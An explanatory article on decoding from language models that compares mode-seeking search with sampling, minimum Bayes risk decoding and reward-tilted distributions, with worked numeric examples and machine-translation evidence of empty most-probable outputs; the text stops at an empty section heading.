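# Choosing the most probable output or sampling from a reward-shaped generative model

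## Ways to get one output from a sequence model

A sequence model, such as a large language model, assigns a probability to every output it could produce for a given input. It may spread that probability over millions of different answers to one question, so a further procedure, usually called decoding, is needed to produce a single answer. Some decoding methods search for the most probable output. Others draw outputs at random, in proportion to their probability, and may then select among the draws. Developers also commonly train a model, or steer it during generation, with a reward, which is a learned score for how much people would like an output. The reward complicates the choice between searching and sampling, since a high probability can then mean either that an output resembles human writing or that similar outputs scored well during training.

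### Probabilities of tokens and of whole outputs

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives next-token probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of these, up to and including a special token that marks the end:

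$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sequence probability, or likelihood, of an output is the product of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a sequence probability of 0.36. Long products become tiny, so researchers usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the surprisal of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Since no token probability exceeds 1, a long output has a low sequence probability even when every token is sensible.

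The output with the highest sequence probability is the mode of the distribution. Checking every candidate is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows roughly $10^{470}$ hundred-token texts (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Mode-seeking decoding, known in the literature as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, is any method that looks for the mode, exactly or approximately. According to Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, the name MAP is a historical accident, because a translation model computes the probability of an output directly, with no prior to update.

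A toy model is enough to show how the common methods differ. Its outputs are two tokens long. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, six second tokens are equally likely, so each output that starts with *a* has probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. After *b*, only one second token is possible, so the output that starts with *b* has probability 0.4, which makes it the mode.

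| Method | What it computes | On the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The most probable next token at every step | *a*, then one of six tied tokens: an output with probability 0.1 |
| Beam search, width K | All one-token extensions of K partial outputs, of which it keeps the K most probable | Width 2 keeps both *a* and *b*, and finds the mode |
| Ancestral sampling | A random draw of each next token with the model's own probability | The mode in 40% of draws, each other output in 10% |
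| Temperature τ | Logits divided by τ before the softmax, then a random draw | At τ = 0.5, *a* comes first in 69% of draws and the mode falls to 31% |
| Top-k sampling | A random draw from the k most probable next tokens, rescaled to sum to 1 | k = 1 is greedy decoding |
| Nucleus (top-p) sampling | A random draw from the smallest set of top next tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold p, rescaled | At p = 0.5 only *a* survives, and the mode can never appear |

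Greedy decoding returns a sequence one quarter as probable as the mode here, because it chooses *a* without considering the probability of the second token. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell note in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that each greedy choice is only locally optimal, so the full sequence is not guaranteed to be the most probable. Beam search reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If *b* had been the third most probable first token, a beam of width 2 would have dropped it before reaching its certain continuation.

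The temperature row is less intuitive. A low temperature moves samples towards the greedy output, although people often describe it as moving them towards the most probable one. This is because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which makes the mode rarer in the toy model. Temperatures above 1 flatten each distribution and have the opposite effect.

Top-k and nucleus truncation address a different problem. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, including thousands that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ assumes, for illustration, that such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token answer would then contain fifteen of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. Everything after the first one would build on it, so a small error at each step can spoil a long sample.

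### What a typical sample looks like

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But the probability of that sequence is $0.6^{100}$, about $6.5\times10^{-23}$, so nobody will ever see it happen. A typical run of 100 tosses has about 60 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than all heads, but there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they make up 8% of runs. Around 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

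Information theory describes this with entropy, the average surprisal of a random draw. For this coin the entropy is 0.97 bits per toss. A sequence with 60 heads has exactly this average surprisal per toss, while the all-heads sequence has only 0.74 bits. The typical set is the set of outputs whose average surprisal is close to the entropy. Samples almost always fall in it, but the mode often does not. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, using a coin that lands heads only 51% of the time.

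Tokens in text depend on one another and outputs differ in length, so the theorem for coin tosses applies to text only by analogy unless the source meets extra conditions. More importantly, an atypical output need not be a bad one, because the best choice depends on the task as well as the distribution. Suppose someone has to predict the 100 tosses and scores a point for each correct call. Calling heads every time scores 60 points on average. Calling a random typical sequence scores about 52, because its 40 calls of tails each succeed only 40% of the time. But if the task is to write a realistic record of 100 tosses, all heads is a terrible answer.

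### Samples and decisions

A decision rule maps a distribution to one preferred output. One such rule is to choose the mode, the most probable output, which greedy decoding and beam search approximate. Ancestral sampling explores the distribution instead, and is not a decision rule in this sense because each sample is drawn at random.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) compared sampling with beam search on six translation directions. Outputs on held-out test sets were scored with METEOR, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation. A single random sample averaged 22.4 and beam search 28.6. When an oracle with access to the human translation chose the best of 30 samples, the average rose to 32.0. The samples therefore included good translations, but a practical system would need a way to recognise them without the human translation. The models were small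 and trained without a reward, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

Decision theory supplies a general way to choose. Let $u(y,h)$ be the utility of returning output $h$ when the ideal answer is $y$. Nobody knows $y$ in advance, so the model's distribution stands in for the uncertainty about it, and the rule is to return the output with the highest expected utility:

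$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[u(y,h)]=\arg\max_{h}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,u(y,h)$$

If the utility is 1 when $h$ matches $y$ exactly and 0 otherwise, every term of the sum vanishes except the one where $y=h$, which leaves $p(h\mid x)$. Maximising expected utility is then the same as finding the mode. Eikema and Aziz call this a well-known result and read it as the justification for mode-seeking decoding, but they also warn that exact match gives no credit to a paraphrase.

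Exact match is the only utility that makes the mode the best choice for every distribution, apart from rescalings that leave the ranking of outputs unchanged. For a particular distribution, the mode can also be best under another utility, as all heads was when each correct call earned a point. Someone who always returns the most probable output, whatever the distribution, is therefore acting as if every near miss were worth nothing, which is reasonable when guessing a password but not when summarising an article.

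In the toy model, suppose the six outputs that start with *a* are different wordings of one answer, and the output that starts with *b* is a different answer. Suppose also that an exact match has utility 1, two different wordings of the same answer have utility $s$ between 0 and 1, and everything else has utility 0. The *b* output then has expected utility 0.4. Each *a* output has expected utility $0.1 + 0.5s$, with 0.1 from itself and $0.5s$ from the other five wordings, so an *a* output is the better choice when $s$ exceeds 0.6. The mode is still the *b* output, because the model splits the 60% probability of the *a* answer across six wordings.

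By the same formula, a random sample cannot have higher expected utility than the best deliberate choice. Its expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of all the outputs that might be drawn, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Under exact match in the toy model, a random sample has an expected utility of 0.22, compared with 0.4 for the mode. Sampling can still be useful when a user wants variety or a later step will choose among several samples, but the utility of a single answer does not include those benefits.

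### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is the expected-utility rule with a graded utility, usually a measure of similarity between two texts. (Risk means expected loss, and minimising that is the same as maximising expected utility.) The exact sum is out of reach, so practitioners draw $N$ samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}$ and return the candidate with the highest average:

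$$\hat h=\arg\max_{h}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}u\big(y^{(n)},h\big)$$

The candidates are often the same $N$ samples. Each sample then gets a score for how closely it resembles the others, and the one with the highest score becomes the output. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes this sample as the one nearest the centre of the group. An odd sample, such as an empty translation, scores poorly whatever its probability, because it resembles none of the others.

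In the translation experiments of 2020, MBR with 30 samples brought the average score to 28.8, about level with beam search. Beam search scored higher on the two German–English directions, which had plentiful training data (37.1 to 34.4), while MBR scored higher on the four directions with little data (26.0 to 24.3). In their later study, Eikema and Aziz raised $N$ from 30 to 405 and found that quality kept improving on all three language pairs they tried. However, comparing 405 candidates against 405 samples takes 164,025 utility evaluations for one sentence. They got better results with fewer evaluations by comparing 1,005 candidates with only 100 samples each.

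Majority voting belongs to the same family. A model solves a mathematics problem many times, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. The utility is 1 if two solutions end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. Welleck and colleagues credit this observation to Bertsch and colleagues. Voting is still an exact-match rule, but it compares only the final answers, which are the part that matters, and ignores the working.

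Because MBR favours the centre of the samples, it can choose badly when they form two distinct groups, as the centre may lie between them. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent instructed to send a customer either repair steps or a draft email to the shop, but not both. Standard MBR selected a reply with a little of each. The researchers then built 3,000 sets of outputs that mixed kinds of response, and checked how often MBR's choice was also the best of its own kind. With two common similarity measures, BERTScore and BLEURT, this happened in 36% and 48% of cases. The mixtures were artificial, so those rates may not carry over to a model whose replies are mostly of one kind. They do show that a similarity measure has built-in assumptions about what makes a good answer. The survey by Welleck and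 colleagues adds that MBR tends to inflate scores on whichever metric it uses as its utility, sometimes by exploiting flaws in that metric.

### Reward models and where they enter

Unlike a similarity measure, which compares an output with other outputs, a reward model scores the output itself. It is a network, usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. This number, $r(x,y)$, is an estimate of how good people would find output $y$ as a response to prompt $x$.

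People are inconsistent when they have to give absolute marks, so developers usually collect comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those choices to scores. It takes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

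Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the comparisons. The weights change a lot in response to a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, and very little in response to one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

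The loss depends only on score differences between outputs for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. A reward of 3 therefore means little on its own, and the comparisons give no reason to trust a ranking of answers across different prompts. The model also assumes that one number per output can account for every choice. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if they don't. It cannot fit circular preferences, where people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

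Replacing the utility $u(y,h)$ with a reward $r(x,h)$ also changes the expected-utility rule. The reward does not depend on an ideal answer $y$, so there is nothing to average over, and the rule becomes "return the output with the highest reward". The sequence model's probabilities then matter only because they determine which candidates are considered, and any error in the reward model directly affects the choice. Welleck and colleagues warn that learned scores are least reliable on outputs unlike those in their training data, and a wide search for high scores tends to find such outputs. This problem is usually called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

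Developers can apply a reward at three points. One is training, where they update the model's weights so that its outputs receive higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the prior model (the model before any reward). Ideally, training ends at the reward-tilted distribution, which is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the reward and renormalised. A single ordinary sample from the reward-tuned model already reflects the reward, and generating it takes no more compute than sampling from the prior.

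The reward model can also help choose an output after generation. The generative model writes several complete outputs, with its weights unchanged, and the reward model scores them. Best-of-N returns the output with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all outputs that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Neither method needs access to the generative model's internals, but each extra candidate requires another full generation.

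The reward can also be applied during generation. Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) takes the most probable next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, scores the results, and adds a multiple of each score to that token's logit before sampling. Other methods score whole steps of reasoning and drop the weak partial outputs. Steering early avoids finishing bad answers, but it makes the reward model's task harder, because the model must predict from a partial output how good the finished one is likely to be. A network trained on finished outputs has not been trained to do this, so developers often train a separate process reward model to score partial ones.

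## Writing down the distribution that a reward produces

Reward training has a particular target distribution, and the formula for that distribution shows what a search for the mode would find and what a random sample would look like. In the formulas below, $p(y)$ is the prior model's probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $q(y)$ is the probability under the model being trained. All three also depend on the prompt, which the notation omits.

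### Maximising reward with no penalty

The simplest training objective is the expected reward, $\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)$. This is a weighted average of the rewards, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest reward. If a single output has the highest reward, the best model under this objective produces that output every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Neither a perfect reward model nor a more thorough search during training would prevent it, because any probability on a second-best output lowers the average reward. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made samples less fluent and less varied. They concede that someone who wants a translation may only care about the best one. Even then, a full distribution lets a system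 measure its uncertainty, and minimum Bayes risk decoding samples from one.

If several outputs tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them has the same expected reward. Ties are normal when a program scores correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores exactly as well as a model that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Learned reward models output real numbers, so exact ties are rare and the optimal model usually puts all its probability on one output.

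### The penalty and the target it creates

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward must rise to justify a given departure:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

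Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total $Z$ gives a proper distribution, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p_+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

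Replacing $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ with $Z\,p_+(y)$ in the previous line then gives

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+)$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The second is zero when $q=p_+$ and negative otherwise, so $p_+$ is the unique best distribution. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which is true whenever the reward has an upper limit.

Korbak and colleagues reach the same formula through Bayes' rule. The prior model supplies the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence and $p_+$ is the posterior. This reading is literal if the reward is the log-probability that an output is acceptable. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta=1$ the target is the prior model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. At $\beta=0.5$ the probability that the text is inoffensive is squared, as if the text had passed two independent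 checks.

Often the most useful form is the ratio of two outputs, since $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p_+(y_1)}{p_+(y_2)}=\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

A very large $\beta$ leaves the prior almost unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, and if several tie, they keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. Expected reward alone doesn't determine how to divide probability among tied outputs, but the penalty does as long as $\beta$ is above zero.

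### The mode of the tilted distribution

Taking logarithms and dropping the constant $Z$ shows that the mode of $p_+$ is the output that maximises

$$\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}$$

One extra unit of reward can make up for a prior probability that is lower by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

Even a factor of 22,000 is small compared with the differences in probability between whole sequences. Suppose a full answer is 100 tokens longer than a curt one, and the extra tokens have an average surprisal of 1 nat. The full answer then needs a reward $100\beta$ higher to overtake the curt one, which is 100 units at $\beta=1$ and 10 units at $\beta=0.1$. A reward gap of only 2 units means that people prefer the better answer 88% of the time. So unless $\beta$ is small, the mode of a reward-tilted distribution keeps the prior's bias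 toward short outputs and toward stock phrases that were common in the training data.

The same multiplication limits the probability of good outputs that the prior rarely produces. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training with automatically checked answers, calls this low-density suppression and treats it as a limit on what such training can discover.

### A stock reply and one wrong score

For example, a prompt might have 1,481 possible replies. One is a stock reply that answers nothing, with prior probability 0.02 and reward 0. Another 1,000 are good answers, each with prior probability 0.0005 and reward 2. The other 480 are weak answers, each with prior probability 0.001 and reward 0. Half of the prior's probability is on good answers, but its mode is the stock reply, which is 40 times as probable as any single good answer.

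At $\beta=1$, the reward multiplies the weight of each good answer by $e^2\approx7.39$. Their total weight rises from 0.5 to 3.69, while the stock reply stays at 0.02 and the weak answers at 0.48, so $Z\approx4.19$. A random sample is good 88% of the time. The stock reply has a probability of 0.48%, or about one in 210 samples, but each good answer has 0.088%, so the stock reply is still the mode and a perfect search would always return it.

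A good answer becomes the mode when $e^{2/\beta}$ exceeds 40, which happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.54. At that point, 98% of samples are already good.

Suppose the example also includes one bad output with a prior probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 10. At $\beta=1$ its weight is $0.000001\times e^{10}\approx0.022$, slightly more than the stock reply's 0.02, so it becomes the mode but still appears in only 0.5% of samples. At $\beta=0.5$ its weight is $0.000001\times e^{20}\approx485$, compared with 27 for all the good answers together, and it has about 95% of the probability.

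| β | Mode before adding the bad output | Good samples before | Mode after adding it | Good samples after | Bad output's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stock reply | 73% | Stock reply | 73% | 0.008% |
| 1 | Stock reply | 88% | Bad output | 88% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | Stock reply | 95% | Bad output | 81% | 15% |
| 0.5 | A good answer | 98% | Bad output | 5% | 95% |

Once the bad output is present, no value of $\beta$ makes a good answer the mode. The bad output becomes more probable than the stock reply at about $\beta=1.01$, long before a good answer could. The share of good samples peaks at 89%, at about $\beta=0.85$, and falls on either side.

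The mode depends on the single highest value of $\log p(y)+r(y)/\beta$, so one stock reply or one badly mis-scored output is enough to spoil it. Lowering $\beta$ cures the first problem and aggravates the second. Sampling depends on the total probability of good and bad outputs, which makes it robust to an isolated error at moderate $\beta$. But it fails when $\beta$ is small enough for one error to dominate, or when errors are numerous: with 100 such bad outputs instead of one, 34% of samples would be bad even at $\beta=1$. Anyone who searches for the mode needs a reward model with no large error anywhere the search can reach. Anyone who samples needs the mis-scored outputs to have little total probability after the tilt. (Best-of-N can only return this bad output if it turns up among the samples.)

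### Reading a reward off probability ratios

Rearranging the formula for $p_+$ gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward, with the trained model $q$ standing in for $p_+$. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels:

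$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_1)}{p(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y_2)}{p(y_2)}\right)$$

Training adjusts $q$ until these probabilities fit the comparisons. The quantity $\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ is the model's implicit reward. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) credit Rafailov and colleagues with the more general point that any model that minimises the KL objective has a "secret" reward of this kind, even if it was trained without a reward model.

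In the stock-reply example with $\beta=1$, before the bad output is added, the stock reply's probability falls from 2% under the prior to 0.48% under the tuned model, a log-ratio of −1.43. Each good answer rises from 0.05% to 0.088%, a log-ratio of 0.57. The log-ratios differ by 2, which equals the difference in reward. Yet the stock reply is still more than five times as probable as any good answer. An output's probability under a tuned model is therefore a poor guide to its reward unless one also knows its probability under the prior. This matters for the measured correlations between likelihood and reward discussed later.

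Implicit rewards, like a reward model's scores, cannot rank answers to different prompts, because $Z$ differs between prompts. They also reflect every training error, because the ratio gives the reward for which the current model would be optimal, whether or not anyone intended that reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implicit reward is undefined where the prior probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. For example, if imperfect training at $\beta=1$ raised the bad output's probability to only 0.01% instead of 0.52%, its implicit reward relative to the stock reply would be about 6 instead of 10, although the two probabilities differ by only half a percentage point.

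### Why a trained model only approximates the target

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways reward training can go wrong. The target distribution can misrepresent what people want, as when the reward model gives a bad output 10 points, or training can fail to reach a correct target. The derivation above allowed $q$ to be any distribution, but a real model can only represent those its network can express, and training has to find a good one among them.

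Dymetman built a small example in which the network cannot express the target. Outputs are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and an output is valid if its first and last tokens match. The trained model generates each token using only the previous one, so it generates the last token without access to the first. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal target spreads its probability over all nine valid outputs. But at $\beta=0.2$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three outputs that repeat one token, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal target gives about 49% to the six valid outputs whose middle token differs, to which the trained model gave little probability.

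The model collapsed because repeating one token was the easy way to produce valid outputs, and a small $\beta$ makes validity worth almost any loss of variety. Among models of this restricted kind, the one closest to the ideal target, measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction, produced valid outputs only about 39% of the time. Dymetman presents the link to large networks as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He also reports that a model able to express the target still collapsed at small $\beta$ when gradient ascent started from the prior, so using a larger network does not always prevent collapse.

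The direction of the divergence also matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+)$ averages over the model's own outputs, which limits the penalty for omitting part of the target. If a target consists of two equally probable groups of answers and the model reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, this divergence is only $\log 2\approx0.69$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,q)$ is infinite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that training of this kind could settle on one high-reward group and abandon the rest. But it also describes a simulation in which the same direction of divergence moved one group of outputs towards a new task and left older abilities intact, so the objective does not always lead to omission.

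In practice, developers also estimate the KL penalty from samples, and the choice of estimator can matter as much as $\beta$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several estimators for training the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Adding the K3 estimator to the reward gave biased gradients, and training collapsed partially or completely at every $\beta$ the researchers tried. Putting K3 in the loss function instead also gave biased gradients, but training was stable.

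A larger $\beta$ doesn't necessarily restore outputs that the model has dropped. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence between the trained model and its starting point in both directions. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence that training penalises. The divergence in the other direction, which is large when the trained model neglects outputs its starting point could produce, fell much more slowly.

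### Preference collapse

In the stock-reply example, everyone agrees on which answers are good. When people disagree, a developer may want a model's answers to reflect the split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a KL penalty, fails to do this even when the reward model is perfect.

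Their standard is preference matching: each output should have a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then A should appear 60% of the time when the choice is between those two. Under the KL-regularised target, the odds are instead

$$\frac{p_+(A)}{p_+(B)}=\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ and a prior that favours neither answer, this gives the desired 60%. At $\beta=0.1$ with the same prior, the human odds of 1.5 become $1.5^{10}\approx58$, and A's probability rises to 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this exponent and concludes that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority.

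Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on the other factor, the prior. At $\beta=1$, a prior that favours A by 99 to 1 gives A 99.3%, and the minority preference for B almost disappears. They call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". But a prior that favours B by 99 to 1 leaves A with only 1.5%, even though most people prefer A. The prior therefore favours whatever the earlier model tended to say, whether or not most people agree with it, while a small $\beta$ on its own always favours the majority.

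To test for the problem, they generated pairs of responses with two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The prior models' relative probabilities for the responses in each pair were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length caused this. If so, the test provides little evidence about opinions. An opinion's share is the total probability of all its wordings, and a long response can be far less probable than a short one even when both express equally common views.

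Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log q(y)$, which on average is the entropy of the model's outputs. The derivation above then goes through with $\beta=1$ and $p(y)$ removed, so the target is exactly $e^{r(y)}$, normalised. They prove that no other regulariser achieves this, apart from extra terms that do not affect the optimum. But removing the prior also removes the only thing that kept nonsense improbable. Most token strings are gibberish, and the reward model has little experience of them. With OPT-1.3B, the plain version produced unreadable text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard method. (Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability, taken as a geometric mean.)

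They therefore proposed a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose prior probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B at $\beta=1$, this reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. On OPT-1.3B, the best result reduced it from 1.16 to 0.68. Responses on Llama-2-7B also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The divergence compares pairs of individual responses, so it has the same weakness as the first test. It also measures agreement with the reward model rather than with people.

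Preference matching is also the wrong goal for many prompts. If a claim is 80% likely given the evidence, a model that always answers "probably" is more useful than one that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. Xiao and colleagues themselves call for preference matching only where there is no single correct answer.

Later work disagrees about the cause of collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes preference collapse to a weak or missing KL penalty, although Xiao and colleagues traced the bias to the penalty's use of the prior as its reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact KL-regularised optimum gives some probability to every output the prior allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak, because every other reply in the example above still had some probability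 when the bad output took 95% of it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. It instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, aiming to make final probabilities proportional to reward.

These accounts are compatible because the formula for the odds contains both causes. A small $\beta$ exaggerates differences in reward, and a lopsided prior distorts the result even when $\beta=1$.

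Changing the type of divergence helps only to a limited extent. Xiao and colleagues show that the prior still enters the target under a broad family of alternatives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and proves that one strategy can still receive nearly all the probability when its reward advantage is large relative to $\beta$. The concentration is much milder, though. Suppose that the best strategy starts with 20% of the probability and earns 1 unit more reward than every other strategy, with $\beta=0.1$. The bound in that proof allows the other strategies a combined probability of up to 8%, whereas the usual direction leaves them about 0.02%.

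Evidence from trained models suggests that the usual KL penalty slows the loss of diversity without stopping it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs despite the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that in path-planning tasks, diversity kept falling without the penalty, while adding it preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. Its analysis suggests that the penalty is worth using when the prior model is already capable, but can hold back learning when the prior is weak.

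## Checking whether the most probable output is degenerate

In the stock-reply example, the mode was a reply that answered nothing, even though half of the prior's probability was on good answers. Real models can have the same fault. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where outputs are short enough for a program to find the exact mode and researchers can compare it with human translations.

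### Exact search in machine translation

Beam search may miss a model's most probable output, so it can't show what that output looks like. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a slower search that always finds it. Their method works because adding a token to a partial translation never raises its probability. Once the search has a complete translation with a probability of, say, 0.001, it can discard every partial translation with a probability below 0.001 and all its continuations. Beam search supplies the first complete translation, and each more probable one raises the threshold. The search ends when no partial translations are left to extend.

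They ran this search on 2,169 English–German news sentences with a standard Transformer, the network design behind most language models. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
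| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. Beam search never returned an empty translation, and about 90% of its misses were cases where the most probable translation was empty. Its good score therefore depended on failing to find the most probable translation.

Beam search usefully misses the empty output because it compares it with unfinished translations. In the first few steps, at least ten partial translations are more probable than the empty output, so a beam of width 10 drops it. Those translations end up less probable than the empty output once they are complete, but beam search has already dropped it by then.

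Several networks had this fault. An older recurrent network had empty modes for 47.7% of sentences, a convolutional one for 41.2% and a larger Transformer for 25.8%. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty.

### Wider beams and shorter outputs

A wider beam finds more probable outputs, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that widening it improves translations only up to a point. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and larger beams lowered quality. Researchers call this decline the beam search curse. In an English–German test in the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at width 10, and wider beams produced translations shorter than the human ones.

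Beam search approaches the mode slowly as the beam widens. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, a beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Someone who tests a few practical widths may therefore see only the start of the decline in output quality.

Much of the decline comes from length bias, the tendency of searches for high-probability outputs to return ones that are too short. Banning the empty output does not remove this bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length.

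Controlling the output length worked much better. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on the 48% of sentences for which the constrained search finished in reasonable time, an easier set on which beam search scored 37.0 and exact search 27.2. Length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, raised exact search to 36.4. Forcing each output to match the length of the human translation raised it to 37.9, although no practical system knows that length in advance. Length therefore explains most of exact search's shortfall on these sentences, since normalisation recovered 9.2 of the 9.8 points. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude from the remaining 0.6 that normalisation leaves the underlying fault in place.

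### Samples from the same kind of model

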